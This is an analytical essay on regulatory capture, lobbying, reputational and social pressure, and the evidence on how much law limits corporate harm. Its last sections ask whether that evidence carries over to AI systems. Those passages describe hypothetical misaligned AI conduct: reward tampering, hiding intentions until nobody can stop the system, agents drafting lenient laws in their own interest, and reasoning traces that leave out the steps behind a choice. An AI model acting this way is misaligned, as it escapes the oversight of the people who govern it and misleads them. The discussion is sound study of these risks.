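A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. As evidence of capture, scholars have repeatedly cited an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was making a prediction, so the letter is not evidence of how the commission later behaved.

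They would ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, specifically enough that others can dispute it.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

By this standard, the label sentence that helped Purdue sell OxyContin does not prove that Purdue had captured the FDA. The agency's reviewers may just have been wrong about slow-release tablets.

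Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced it. They suspect weak capture is common. If they are right, capture is usually a reason to repair a regulation, though critics of government often cite it as a reason for repeal.

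The test is demanding, so it will miss some real cases. Intent is the hardest part to show because the best evidence is usually in a company's private files. The public learned what tobacco executives intended only after years of lawsuits.

### The 2016 drug-enforcement law

A law about opioid shipments shows how hard the test is to apply. The DEA can immediately stop a distributor from shipping opioids by suspending its registration before any hearing, as it did to a Cardinal Health warehouse in Florida in 2012. The agency must first find an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that no statute defined for decades.

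The U.S. Congress's *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* defined the danger the DEA must show before it can immediately suspend a company's registration. There must be "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. In the slower, ordinary procedure for revoking a registration, the act now requires the DEA to invite the company to submit a plan for correcting its faults, and then consider whether to drop or postpone the case.

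Pharmaceutical Commerce, a trade publication, called the law a feather in the cap of the drug distributors' association, which had pushed for it for several years. In October 2017, *The Washington Post* and the television program *60 Minutes* reported that, according to a Justice Department official's email, the House bill was written by Linden Barber, a former DEA lawyer who had gone on to represent drug companies. Tom Marino, a Republican, was the bill's main sponsor in the House. In the Senate, Orrin Hatch, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, offered the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2015* as a substitute text.

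Both chambers passed the bill by unanimous consent, as the National Law Review notes, and President Obama signed it on April 19, 2016. No member cast a recorded vote, so a study comparing contributions with votes would have had no voting data for this bill.

John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, wrote that the new standard made it all but logically impossible to suspend a distributor. A pill in a distributor's warehouse has to pass through a pharmacy before it can hurt anyone, so the agency may struggle to show that the threat is immediate. Defenders reply that the definition covers likely drug abuse as well as likely death. Hatch also said that the DEA and the Justice Department had helped negotiate the wording and did not oppose the final bill.

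The enforcement figures are inconclusive. In *Statement of Demetra Ashley*, Ashley (2017) told the Senate on the DEA's behalf that about 980 registrants a year had lost their registrations since 2011, fewer than 30 of them (less than 3%) through immediate suspensions. She added that the combined number of immediate suspensions and ordinary proceedings had more than doubled between 2014 and 2017. But that total could have risen even if immediate suspensions fell, and it includes cases against doctors and pharmacies. The *Post* had earlier reported that immediate suspensions dropped from 65 in fiscal 2011 to nine in fiscal 2014. The law came after that drop, so it can't have caused it, although it may have made a recovery harder.

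The law probably had a limited effect on deaths. Prescriptions for some of the strongest opioids had been declining since 2014, by Ashley's account, and illicit fentanyl was driving the increase in overdoses. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry clearly wanted the change and worked for it, and the text shifted in its favor. But nobody has shown how far the change harmed the public interest, so capture is plausible but unproven.

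### Lobbying as a source of information

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and there is a practical case for letting companies use it. A regulator setting the cap on solvent needs to know what each tonne is worth to the plant, and the plant's manager knows this best. More rules would be badly drafted if companies could not object to them.

Some defenders of the 2016 law did not sell drugs. When the DEA stops a distributor's shipments, pharmacies can run short and people in severe pain may go without medicine, a harm that an agency devoted to catching criminals could easily underrate. The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group, made this argument when it urged Congress to keep the law. A 2018 report by Senator Claire McCaskill's staff found that the foundation had received about $2.9 million from opioid makers since 2012. The money doesn't make the argument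 wrong, but it makes it harder for a legislator to judge how much of the support was independent.

The case for lobbying is strongest when others can check the information lobbyists provide. Anyone could look up the rates in the 2004 tax holiday. But when DuPont lobbied over the chemicals act in 1976, it was keeping its findings on PFOA from the public.

### Changing the rules and tampering with rewards

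*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likens the use of legal loopholes to reward hacking, and companies' influence on the law itself to reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of whatever issues its rewards. The paper illustrates tampering with a bear cub that learns to do tricks for fish but, once full-grown, can take the fish out of the trainer's hands. By this analogy, a plant that switches to an unregulated solvent is reward hacking, while one that gets the cap repealed is reward tampering.

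Comparing lobbying to reward tampering exaggerates what companies can do. An AI system that tampers with its reward sets its own reward, but a company has to persuade legislators, and its opponents can argue back. Lobbying is also legal and partly public. The paper argues that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the best strategy for a pure reward maximizer that is able to do it, and that such a system would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Companies with no PAC fall far short of this. Perhaps political influence is less profitable than the headline figures suggest, or perhaps companies are not very good at pursuing it. If the second explanation is right, a more capable optimizer would pursue influence harder.

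Obeying the law would not prevent a system from lobbying to change it. Holtman's compliance module would remove bribery from the list of possible actions but leave lobbying, and the system would choose to lobby if it expected that to yield the most profit.

AI companies already lobby over the laws that will govern their products. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and that summer Congress considered stopping states from enforcing such laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea in July by 99 votes to 1, which shows that a wealthy industry can lose badly. In August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. But AI companies don't all want the same rules. Anthropic backed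 California's law on AI safety disclosures, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor regulation.

A company that wants a looser rule has to convince the person drafting it, but Kolt describes a more direct route, in which AI agents help to write the law they are supposed to follow. A Brazilian city used AI to draft an ordinance in 2023, the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly wants to use AI to write regulations. An agent might draft lenient rules on cryptocurrency because it or other agents would use cryptocurrency to trade. It could get the same result by enforcing the existing rules loosely.

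The cryptocurrency case is hypothetical, and human legislators can still reject a draft. Kolt's real example is Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, which is a company document rather than a law. Anthropic's staff invited several Claude models to help write it, and the document credits them. Kolt also warns that if a few underlying models do most of the drafting and judging, a bias in one of them could affect both the text of a law and the rulings that interpret it. Governments commonly bar officials from deciding matters they have a financial stake in. A similar rule could keep AI agents from drafting laws about AI agents, but it would be hard to apply, because agents that trade, hire and sign contracts would have a stake in most commercial law.

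## Reputation, social norms and consumer pressure

A company that persuades legislators to loosen a law still has to deal with customers, workers and neighbors, who may object to what the law now allows. If their objections have held companies back, an organization restrained only by law would do more harm than the corporate record suggests. How much more depends on whom companies hurt and who finds out about it.

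### What a lost reputation costs

Economists estimate the value of a reputation with event studies, which compare how a share price moved when news broke with how the rest of the market would predict it to move. Suppose shares in the chemical plant's owner fall 6% on the day a newspaper reports illegal dumping, when the market's movement alone would predict a 1% fall. The news then accounts for about five percentage points. Researchers convert that loss into money, subtract the fines, damages and cleanup costs, and attribute the rest to reputation, meaning that investors expect customers to leave, suppliers to demand better terms and lenders to charge more. This remainder also includes any errors in the other amounts. For example, if investors overestimate the fine, the excess is counted as lost reputation.

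Accounting fraud requires another subtraction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that would be $380 million, divided roughly like this:

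| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | $93 million |
| Expected legal penalties | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | $253 million |

For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when it was caught. If one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, the expected extra loss is about $1.03 per dollar. That is still a serious deterrent for shareholders, but a manager who sells his shares before the fraud is discovered escapes much of the loss.

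The result for pollution was very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators' shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost, which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation. According to Mirova's summary of the paper, it covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press reports cut share values by 1.69% on average. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, got the same result with newer data.

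This is probably because the victims were different. An investor who learns that a company lied in its accounts has reason to fear that it will cheat him next, but a paper mill's customers have no reason to doubt the quality of its paper because the mill killed fish.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) tested this explanation in Britain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. From 2001 to 2011, British financial regulators announced each case only once, when it was finished, and included the fine, so investors did not have to guess its size. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine, but only for companies that had wronged their own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, as in money laundering cases, the announcement had no effect on the share price. In a VoxEU column, the same economists conclude that fines should be much larger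 when outsiders are the victims.

Reputation therefore does the least to prevent harm to third parties, which is also the harm a company has the least reason of its own to avoid. These studies also cover only announced violations, so they offer little evidence about harm that broke no law.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity can still work if somebody is able to use it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety rules, but it and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year. In 2009 OSHA adopted a nationwide policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions.

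Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the penalty cutoff for press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is much like one with $39,000, except that it is far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. If safety improves more at the first one's neighbors, publicity is probably the reason. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. One release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections, presumably because an inspection mainly changes one workplace while a news story can reach every similar employer in the area. Injuries also fell. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), estimated that a release was equivalent to at least 40 inspections, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

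Safety improved only where unions were strong. This is probably because workers with bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acted first to avoid those demands.

This kind of publicity also depends on the government, which can stop providing it without repealing any safety rules. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) noted in February 2025 that OSHA had not issued a press release since January 16. The trade magazine ENR described a similar halt to enforcement releases early in the first Trump administration. By February 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* page again listed citations, including one after sewage gas killed two people.

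### Why pulp mills did more than the law required

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, mostly by interviewing managers, regulators and activists. The mills released on average 37% of the water pollution their permits allowed, although under the boundary argument a profit-seeking mill should pollute up to its limit.

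Part of that gap was a margin of safety in case equipment broke down, much as a driver might stay 5 mph under the limit on a well-policed highway. That caution is a response to law, but the mills also spent money on things no law required. One mill's manager explained, "We want people to know we are here, but not through their noses." Another mill paid $13 million for odor controls, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50.

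Managers said that besides a legal permit and a profit, they needed a "social license", meaning acceptance by the local community and the wider public. Neighbors can oppose the next permit, sue, or call a reporter, though they cannot formally revoke a social license. One mill with poor local relations faced the expense of shipping its waste to a distant site because residents opposed a new dump.

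Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, compared social pressure with regulation as explanations for the mills' pollution levels. They concluded that tighter regulation and growing political pressure had caused the large improvements of the previous three decades. Local pressure and managers' attitudes helped explain the considerable differences that remained between mills. By a standard measure of organic pollution, the three cleanest mills released 23% as much as the three dirtiest.

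In one comparison of two mills under the same state's laws, the mill with an exemplary record stood on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices, while the one with a worse record was the main employer in a remote company town. This fits the idea of a social license, but the researchers could not quantify social pressure, and managers have an obvious motive to describe themselves as good neighbors.

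The social license mostly protected people from what they could see and smell. Odor was usually the community's first concern, although regulators generally considered its environmental impact minimal. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, found that small trucking firms faced minimal social pressure. Their diesel exhaust harms people who don't know which truck it came from. The study concluded that trucking would not become much cleaner without strong direct regulation.

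### Boycotts and the price of conscience

Consumers can stop a company from doing something lawful. In 1995 Shell had the British government's approval to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, German drivers boycotted Shell's gas stations, and the company gave up the plan. Greenpeace later apologized for greatly overestimating how much oil was on board. A boycott can work much faster than a court, partly because boycotters don't have to prove their claims first.

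Greenpeace also organized a German boycott of paper bleached with chlorine, a process that produces the poison dioxin. Between 1991 and 1998, the highest level of chlorinated pollution from British Columbia's pulp mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton to 0.72, although the province had also ordered the mills to eliminate this pollution. One American mill cut its chlorinated pollution far more than the other American mills in the sample because European customers worried about dioxin in its diapers. Those customers were protecting their own children, so the case fits the pattern in share prices.

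Consumers sometimes punish companies for harming strangers, but mildly. The economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings studied BP's gas stations after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed an explosion that killed 11 workers. In the month after the spill began, the stations sold about 4% less fuel and earned 2.9 cents less per gallon. Prices fell less where BP had advertised its environmental credentials more heavily before the spill, so a company can partly protect itself from consumer punishment by advertising, without becoming any safer.

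People also tend to promise more than they pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. Stated amounts were typically 35% higher than actual payments, and in some studies they were several times higher. Still, ethical labels can affect what people buy. When Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put fair trade labels on coffee in 26 American grocery stores, sales rose by almost 10%. After a price increase, buyers of the more expensive labeled coffee mostly kept buying it, while buyers of the cheaper labeled coffee switched to other brands.

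A Canadian company invested early in chlorine-free bleaching, expecting customers to pay extra for the pulp. The customers wouldn't pay more, the mill lost money, and the company replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues report that managers at other mills took this as an example of how not to proceed.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about harm before anyone outside the company does. In 2010 Dyck, Morse and Zingales published a study of who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, which polices such fraud.

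Most employees have good reasons to keep quiet about fraud. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, the person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. But federal law pays people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and health care companies often bill the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Health care companies differ from the others in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter.

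The law can also compensate people who suffer for speaking up. In one of the February 2026 cases, the Labor Department ordered Texas companies to pay more than $200,000 in back wages and damages to workers they had fired for raising concerns about asbestos.

Employees can object to their company's conduct on grounds of conscience even when it is legal. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to journalists and regulators in 2021. Much of what they described, including the ranking of adults' feeds, was legal. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a lawful military contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. Google's engineers had unusual leverage because they could easily find other jobs. The DuPont employee who stayed silent about PFOA to protect his paycheck was probably more typical.

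### Voluntary commitments in 2025 and 2026

Many companies have made public promises that go beyond the law, but they abandoned several prominent ones when the politics changed. By early January 2025, the six largest American banks had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had pledged to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The alliance shut down that October. A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, the largest of them, withdrew. The group later said it would restart in 2026 with a pledge that no longer required members to aim for 2050.

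Law had contributed to these departures. Republican state officials were investigating whether joint climate pledges broke antitrust law, and BlackRock said its membership had led to legal inquiries. Governments can therefore weaken voluntary restraints as well as strengthen them. Leaving an alliance doesn't prove that a bank changed its lending, and some banks said they would keep their own targets. But Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero goal for the emissions it finances.

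Customers did object to some reversals. Target faced a boycott after it cut back its diversity programs in January 2025, and its comparable sales fell 3.8% in the following quarter. Its chief executive listed the reaction among the causes, along with tariffs and weak consumer confidence, but said the company couldn't separate their effects. Costco kept its programs, and its shareholders cast more than 98% of their votes against a proposal challenging those programs.

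### Where informal pressure runs out

People can't object to a harm they don't know about, and much of what they know comes from legal requirements. American factories must publish their estimated emissions of many toxic chemicals. British Columbia published a list of mills with environmental violations, and staff at one mill said the list kept them in compliance because the public was more demanding than the regulators. A New Zealand law gave residents the right to challenge permits, and one mill then received 169 submissions. The tobacco companies' internal memos and DuPont's tests of tap water became public largely because courts made the companies hand them over.

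Nobody boycotted Teflon over PFOA in 1984, because the people drinking the chemical did not know it was in their water. When a harm becomes known, the victims may be too poor or disorganized to press their case, or may live too far from the company's customers to be heard.

Consumer pressure also depends on customers being able to switch to another company. Teenagers stay on Instagram because their friends are there, and a household usually can't choose which company delivers its electricity. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) links power companies' violations to a financial burden on customers through electricity prices, while the companies' operating income was unaffected. Competition eased that burden, but customers of a supplier with no competitors can end up paying for its misconduct.

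## How much harm the law prevents and how much it leaves

The famous corporate cases, from tobacco to the 2008 financial crisis, show that lawful harm is possible but not how common it is. They are famous because they went badly wrong, and nobody writes the history of a solvent that a company tested, found harmful and never sold. The United States has roughly six million companies with employees, and critics of relying on law keep returning to a few dozen of them.

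Known cases also leave out harm that nobody has discovered. The public learned about PFOA largely because of one lawyer, and other harmful chemicals may still be unnoticed. A rare case can also do enormous damage, as leaded gasoline did, so adding up harm is more useful than counting guilty companies. Nobody can calculate the total for the whole economy, but researchers have seriously tried to do so for pollution and workplace injuries.

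### Cleaner factories

Emissions of the most common air pollutants from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output grew substantially. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining*, tested three explanations: dirty production moved abroad, factories became more productive, or regulation made them clean up.

They first divided manufacturing into 1,440 products and calculated what factories would have emitted if making each product had still polluted as much as it did in 1990. Almost the whole decline came from making the same products with less pollution, and very little came from changes in the mix of products, so the country had not simply moved its most polluting production overseas.

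They then used a model of firms' decisions to estimate the shadow price of pollution, which combines the effect of hundreds of overlapping rules into one number. This price more than doubled. When they changed only regulation in the model and held everything else at 1990 levels, most of the decline in pollution still happened. Trade and productivity had small effects.

This method infers the price from the same emissions that price is supposed to explain, so anything else that made factories cleaner, such as angry neighbors, could look like regulation. Carbon dioxide provides a check, because the same factories emitted it but hardly any law limited it. Shapiro and Walker found that its shadow price stayed flat while those of most regulated pollutants rose by 100% to 250%. The check is imperfect, since factories could remove some pollutants with filters and scrubbers but had no affordable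 equivalent for carbon dioxide. Still, if conscience or reputation had driven the cleanup, it would probably have had some effect on carbon dioxide too.

Longer records fit this explanation. *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy*, by Muller, estimates that air pollution did damage worth about 30% of American output after the Second World War and under 10% in 2016. Damage grew faster than the economy before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and more slowly afterward. But the improvement can reverse. Clay and Muller link a rise in fine-particle pollution between 2016 and 2018 to 9,700 additional early deaths in 2018. They examine weaker enforcement, wildfires and economic growth as possible causes.

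### Random safety inspections

A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate how much workplace inspections reduce injuries, because inspectors often visit just after a serious accident and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway. California's safety agency unintentionally solved this problem from 1996 to 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random.

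*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the benefit lasted at least five years. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The injury data came from insurance claims, because inspectors often make employers keep better injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit.

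*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) also found that random federal inspections cut serious injuries, by 9%. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) used the injury-rate cutoff for targeting federal inspections and also found that inspections made workers safer. According to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget by predicting where inspections would do the most good.

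These figures measure the effect of one extra inspection and leave out most of what safety law does, because the uninspected workplaces had to follow the same rules and fear of an inspection may have made them safer too. Levine (2012) acknowledged this limit in testimony to Congress and estimated, very roughly, that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. If that estimate is even close, many employers had been losing money by running dangerous workplaces, which looks more like incompetence than a deliberate choice to save money.

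### Companies that governed territory

All these studies took place in a country that already had courts, police and elected legislatures. Some earlier companies operated almost without them.

The English East India Company, founded in 1600 as a trading company, gained the right in 1765 to collect taxes in Bengal, where its army was already the dominant power. Famine followed a drought in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the company's governor, told its directors in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though some modern historians put the toll far lower. He also reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because its officials had used force to keep revenue up. In 1621, the Dutch East India Company's forces killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 people of the Banda Islands to secure a monopoly on nutmeg.

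The owner of the river plant doesn't consider conquering the town downstream, partly because the law forbids it. Laws against conquest are so well established that people overlook them when listing what regulation has achieved.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to law. Governments of the time also conquered and plundered, and millions of Indians died in famines after the British Crown took over from the company in 1858. In Bengal, the company was hardly breaking the law, because it was the government. Its record is better evidence of how a profit-seeking organization behaves when the people it harms have no court to go to and no say in the rules.

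### Air pollution within the legal limits

Modern companies still do a great deal of damage that the law permits. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the harm from air pollution for every American industry in 2002. Their method had four steps:

1. For each of about 10,000 sources, such as a power plant, they used a model of wind and chemistry to predict how one more ton of emissions would change the air in every county.
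2. They estimated the resulting deaths, illnesses and damage to crops and buildings, and put a dollar value on them.
3. They multiplied the damage per ton by the number of tons the source emitted.
4. They added up the damage for each industry and compared it with the industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it paid for materials and services.

The total damage was $184 billion a year. Coal-fired power plants did $53 billion of damage while adding only about $24 billion of value. Six other industries, including waste incineration and stone quarrying, also did more damage than they added in value. Early deaths made up 94% of the damage from coal plants, so the result depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Under other reasonable assumptions, the plants' damage ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 times their value added, although the ranking of industries hardly changed.

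Much of this pollution was legal, because most American rules let a plant emit for free up to a set standard. A national cap limited sulfur dioxide from coal plants, but Muller and colleagues consider it far too high. They calculate that the harm would have been about $30 billion a year lower if the cap had been set at the point where cutting another ton cost as much as the damage from that ton. The river plant's cap was too high by the same measure.

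The estimate attributes too much harm to companies in some cases. Sewage treatment has one of the worst ratios of damage to value added, but local governments run most of it, and the accounts value it only at the fees it charges, which may be much less than clean water is worth. The estimate also values every ton of pollution at the damage done by the last one, which overstates the total if each ton does more harm as the air gets dirtier. But it leaves out water pollution and noise, and its main figures exclude carbon dioxide. Damage above value added doesn't mean the country should close its coal plants immediately, since people would have paid far more than the market price for electricity.

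*Fine particulate matter damages and value added in the US economy* (Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller, 2019) found that damage fell by more than 20% between 2008 and 2014, and that farms had overtaken utilities as the largest source. Stanford University puts the remaining damage in 2014 at $790 billion, or about 5% of national output. That is far above the $184 billion estimated for 2002, probably more because the methods differ than because the air got dirtier, so the totals are uncertain.

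### Carbon, cigarettes, food and alcohol

Most companies can still emit carbon dioxide without paying for the damage. In 2023, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer estimated that damage for about 15,000 listed companies around the world. They counted each company's direct emissions and used an estimate of $190 in worldwide harm per ton. The damage averaged 44% of a company's operating profit.

The median was only 3.6%, according to the University of Mannheim (2023), so the typical company does little climate damage. Utilities, materials, energy and transportation account for 89% of the total. A study of typical companies would therefore miss most of the harm, and a study of notorious ones would exaggerate how common it is. Most of the emissions figures are estimates because few companies report their own.

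Greenstone and colleagues also say that nobody can divide responsibility for these emissions between companies and their customers. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) an example from his move to Boston. The moving company's emissions counted as corporate, but the emissions from hauling his books himself did not. Driving the company out of business would only have made him haul the rest himself.

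In *Carbon Burden*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2025) give an even larger estimate, putting the cost of all future American emissions at $87 trillion, or 131% of the value of the country's corporate shares. They treat every ton the country emits as corporate, though they accept that households share the blame. Counting only direct emissions, they estimate that 13% of companies will do more climate damage than their shares are worth. These figures depend on forecasts far into the future and on how much weight future people's losses get. Changing that weight moves the cost of a ton emitted in 2024 from $128 to $356.

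*Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) attributes at least a third of the world's deaths to tobacco, ultra-processed food, fossil fuels and alcohol. Selling these products is legal in most countries, so many of these deaths would count as lawful harm. But the figure covers whole industries, and some producers are not ordinary profit-seeking firms. The biggest cigarette maker is a Chinese state monopoly, and governments own several of the biggest oil companies. People brewed alcohol long before corporations sold it, so they would still drink without corporations. Totals like this can also count a death twice, for example when someone both smoked and drank heavily.

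### Benefits beside the harms

Companies also create value that doesn't appear in their profits. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by William Nordhaus, one of the economists who estimated the air pollution damage, that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Others therefore gain roughly $44 for every dollar an innovator keeps. Innovators capture about 7% at first, and that share shrinks over time.

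Carbon damage worth 44% of profit looks small by comparison, but the two figures can't simply be subtracted, because many profits don't come from innovation. Leaded gasoline was also an innovation, and it would look like a gain if we counted the better engines but not the harm from the lead.

More importantly, the benefits rarely depend on the harm. DuPont could have gone on making Teflon and burned the waste at little cost. Greenstone and colleagues calculate that direct emissions would fall by 70% if every company above its industry's median for carbon damage per dollar of profit came down to that median. This exaggerates how easy the cut would be, since companies in the same industry can make quite different things, but it suggests that much of the damage is avoidable.

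A law is worth having if avoiding the harm costs less than the harm itself, however useful the product that causes it is. The Clean Air Act passes that test easily. *A comprehensive review/expert statement on environmental risk factors of cardiovascular disease* cites an estimate that the Act's benefits were about 30 times its costs.

### Which harms the law stops

Law has worked best on harm that people can see soon after it happens and that has a known victim and source. A worker who loses a finger in a machine knows the same day who is responsible, and an inspector can check whether the machine has a guard. Smokestack pollution is harder to regulate because nobody can say which plant caused a particular case of asthma, but regulators can require a meter on the smokestack. Shapiro and Walker note that by 2008, just over half of the nitrogen oxide emissions that factories reported had been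 measured directly.

Four kinds of harm have been much harder to stop:

| Kind of harm | Example | Why the law struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Carbon emissions | Many of the victims can't yet vote or sue |
| Diffuse | Air pollution from farms | Nobody can trace a death to one field, and agencies usually estimate the emissions |
| Novel | Facebook's 2018 ranking formula | No lawmaker had written a rule for it |
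| Known only to the firm | PFOA in tap water | Regulators can't limit a danger they haven't heard of |

The harm from PFOA belonged in all four rows of the table, which helps explain why DuPont avoided consequences for so long. The harm from leaded gasoline was delayed and diffuse, and the first federal limit came 50 years after the fuel went on sale. Measurement eventually made that harm visible enough to regulate, so a harm can move out of the table.

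Lawmakers and regulators sometimes fail to prevent a harm even when they know about it. Congress knew how harmful cigarettes were when it chose to keep them legal in 2009, and regulators knew how much sulfur dioxide coal plants emitted when the cap on those emissions was far too high. Both industries had money, organization and millions of customers who wanted the product. A coal plant's victims were scattered across many states, and most never knew its smoke had made them ill.

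## Whether the evidence carries over to AI systems

People ran the coal plants, cigarette companies and banks whose harm the law failed to stop. Applying this evidence to AI assumes that an AI system with a goal, limited mainly by law, would behave enough like an organization of people for the comparison to hold. Some writers find the comparison reassuring because companies have been powerful for centuries without destroying the world.

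### Why corporations have not ruined the world

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, took a standard argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe and replaced the AI with corporations. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) The altered argument goes roughly like this:

1. Corporations pursue goals.
2. It is hard to give them a goal that would be safe to pursue without limit. "Maximize revenue" works for a while and then damages society.
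3. Corporations are more capable than any individual, so they will gather power until they control the future.
4. The future will therefore be very bad.

Few people believe the conclusion, so Grace thinks the original argument is missing a step. Corporations might be safe because the people in them can restrain them, because they aren't smart enough, or because they don't pursue their goals consistently. Anyone who fears AI but not corporations has to say which of these reasons matters and show that it doesn't apply to AI.

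Grace's argument is about extinction. She agrees that companies cause real problems but thinks people have kept them under control. In one future she imagines, superintelligent systems try to maximize Amazon's market share "within broad legality". People buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never seems a good way to increase sales. Critics of relying on law need only the weaker claim that a law-abiding optimizer can do great harm, and leaded gasoline supports that claim even though the world survived it.

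People who find the AI argument convincing reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Its employees are a small fraction of all people, only partly share its goals, and are hard to coordinate. AI developers can keep making their systems more capable, so AI might eventually overcome these limits. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast about AI that corporate history can't confirm.

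Corporations are also weaker than governments, some of which have killed millions of people or built nuclear arsenals. No government would let a company own such an arsenal, so modern companies may show restraint partly because governments are more powerful. The English East India Company, which had an army and faced no effective court in Bengal, showed far less restraint. If companies show restraint because governments are more powerful, their example is reassuring only for AI systems that governments can still overpower.

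### What a company's people prevent

In the Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, explains that size makes companies superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. Boeing designs a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft entering a tournament of the board game Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, which is why companies often act less cleverly than their smartest employee. Companies also think no faster than their staff do.

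A company's staff also have their own interests. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive assassinated, but the people who arranged the killing would bear most of the legal risk. Arbital gives this as one reason companies don't do everything that would benefit them. It grants that tobacco companies behaved psychopathically toward the outside world, but adds that even their staff would balk at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included.

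This restraint was fairly weak in the corporate cases. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the illegal software, and a DuPont employee kept quiet about PFOA. But people did leave evidence behind. Frances Haugen copied Facebook's documents, and tobacco and chemical executives wrote incriminating memos that courts later made public. *Law-Following AI* warns that AI henchmen would have no reason to betray their employer for a lighter sentence, and that their owner might be able to erase their memories.

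An AI agent could also leave better evidence than a company does, because its developer can record all its actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Law-Following AI* suggests that courts could treat this text somewhat like a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. But a model might leave out the steps that determined its choice, which would make the text less reliable as evidence.

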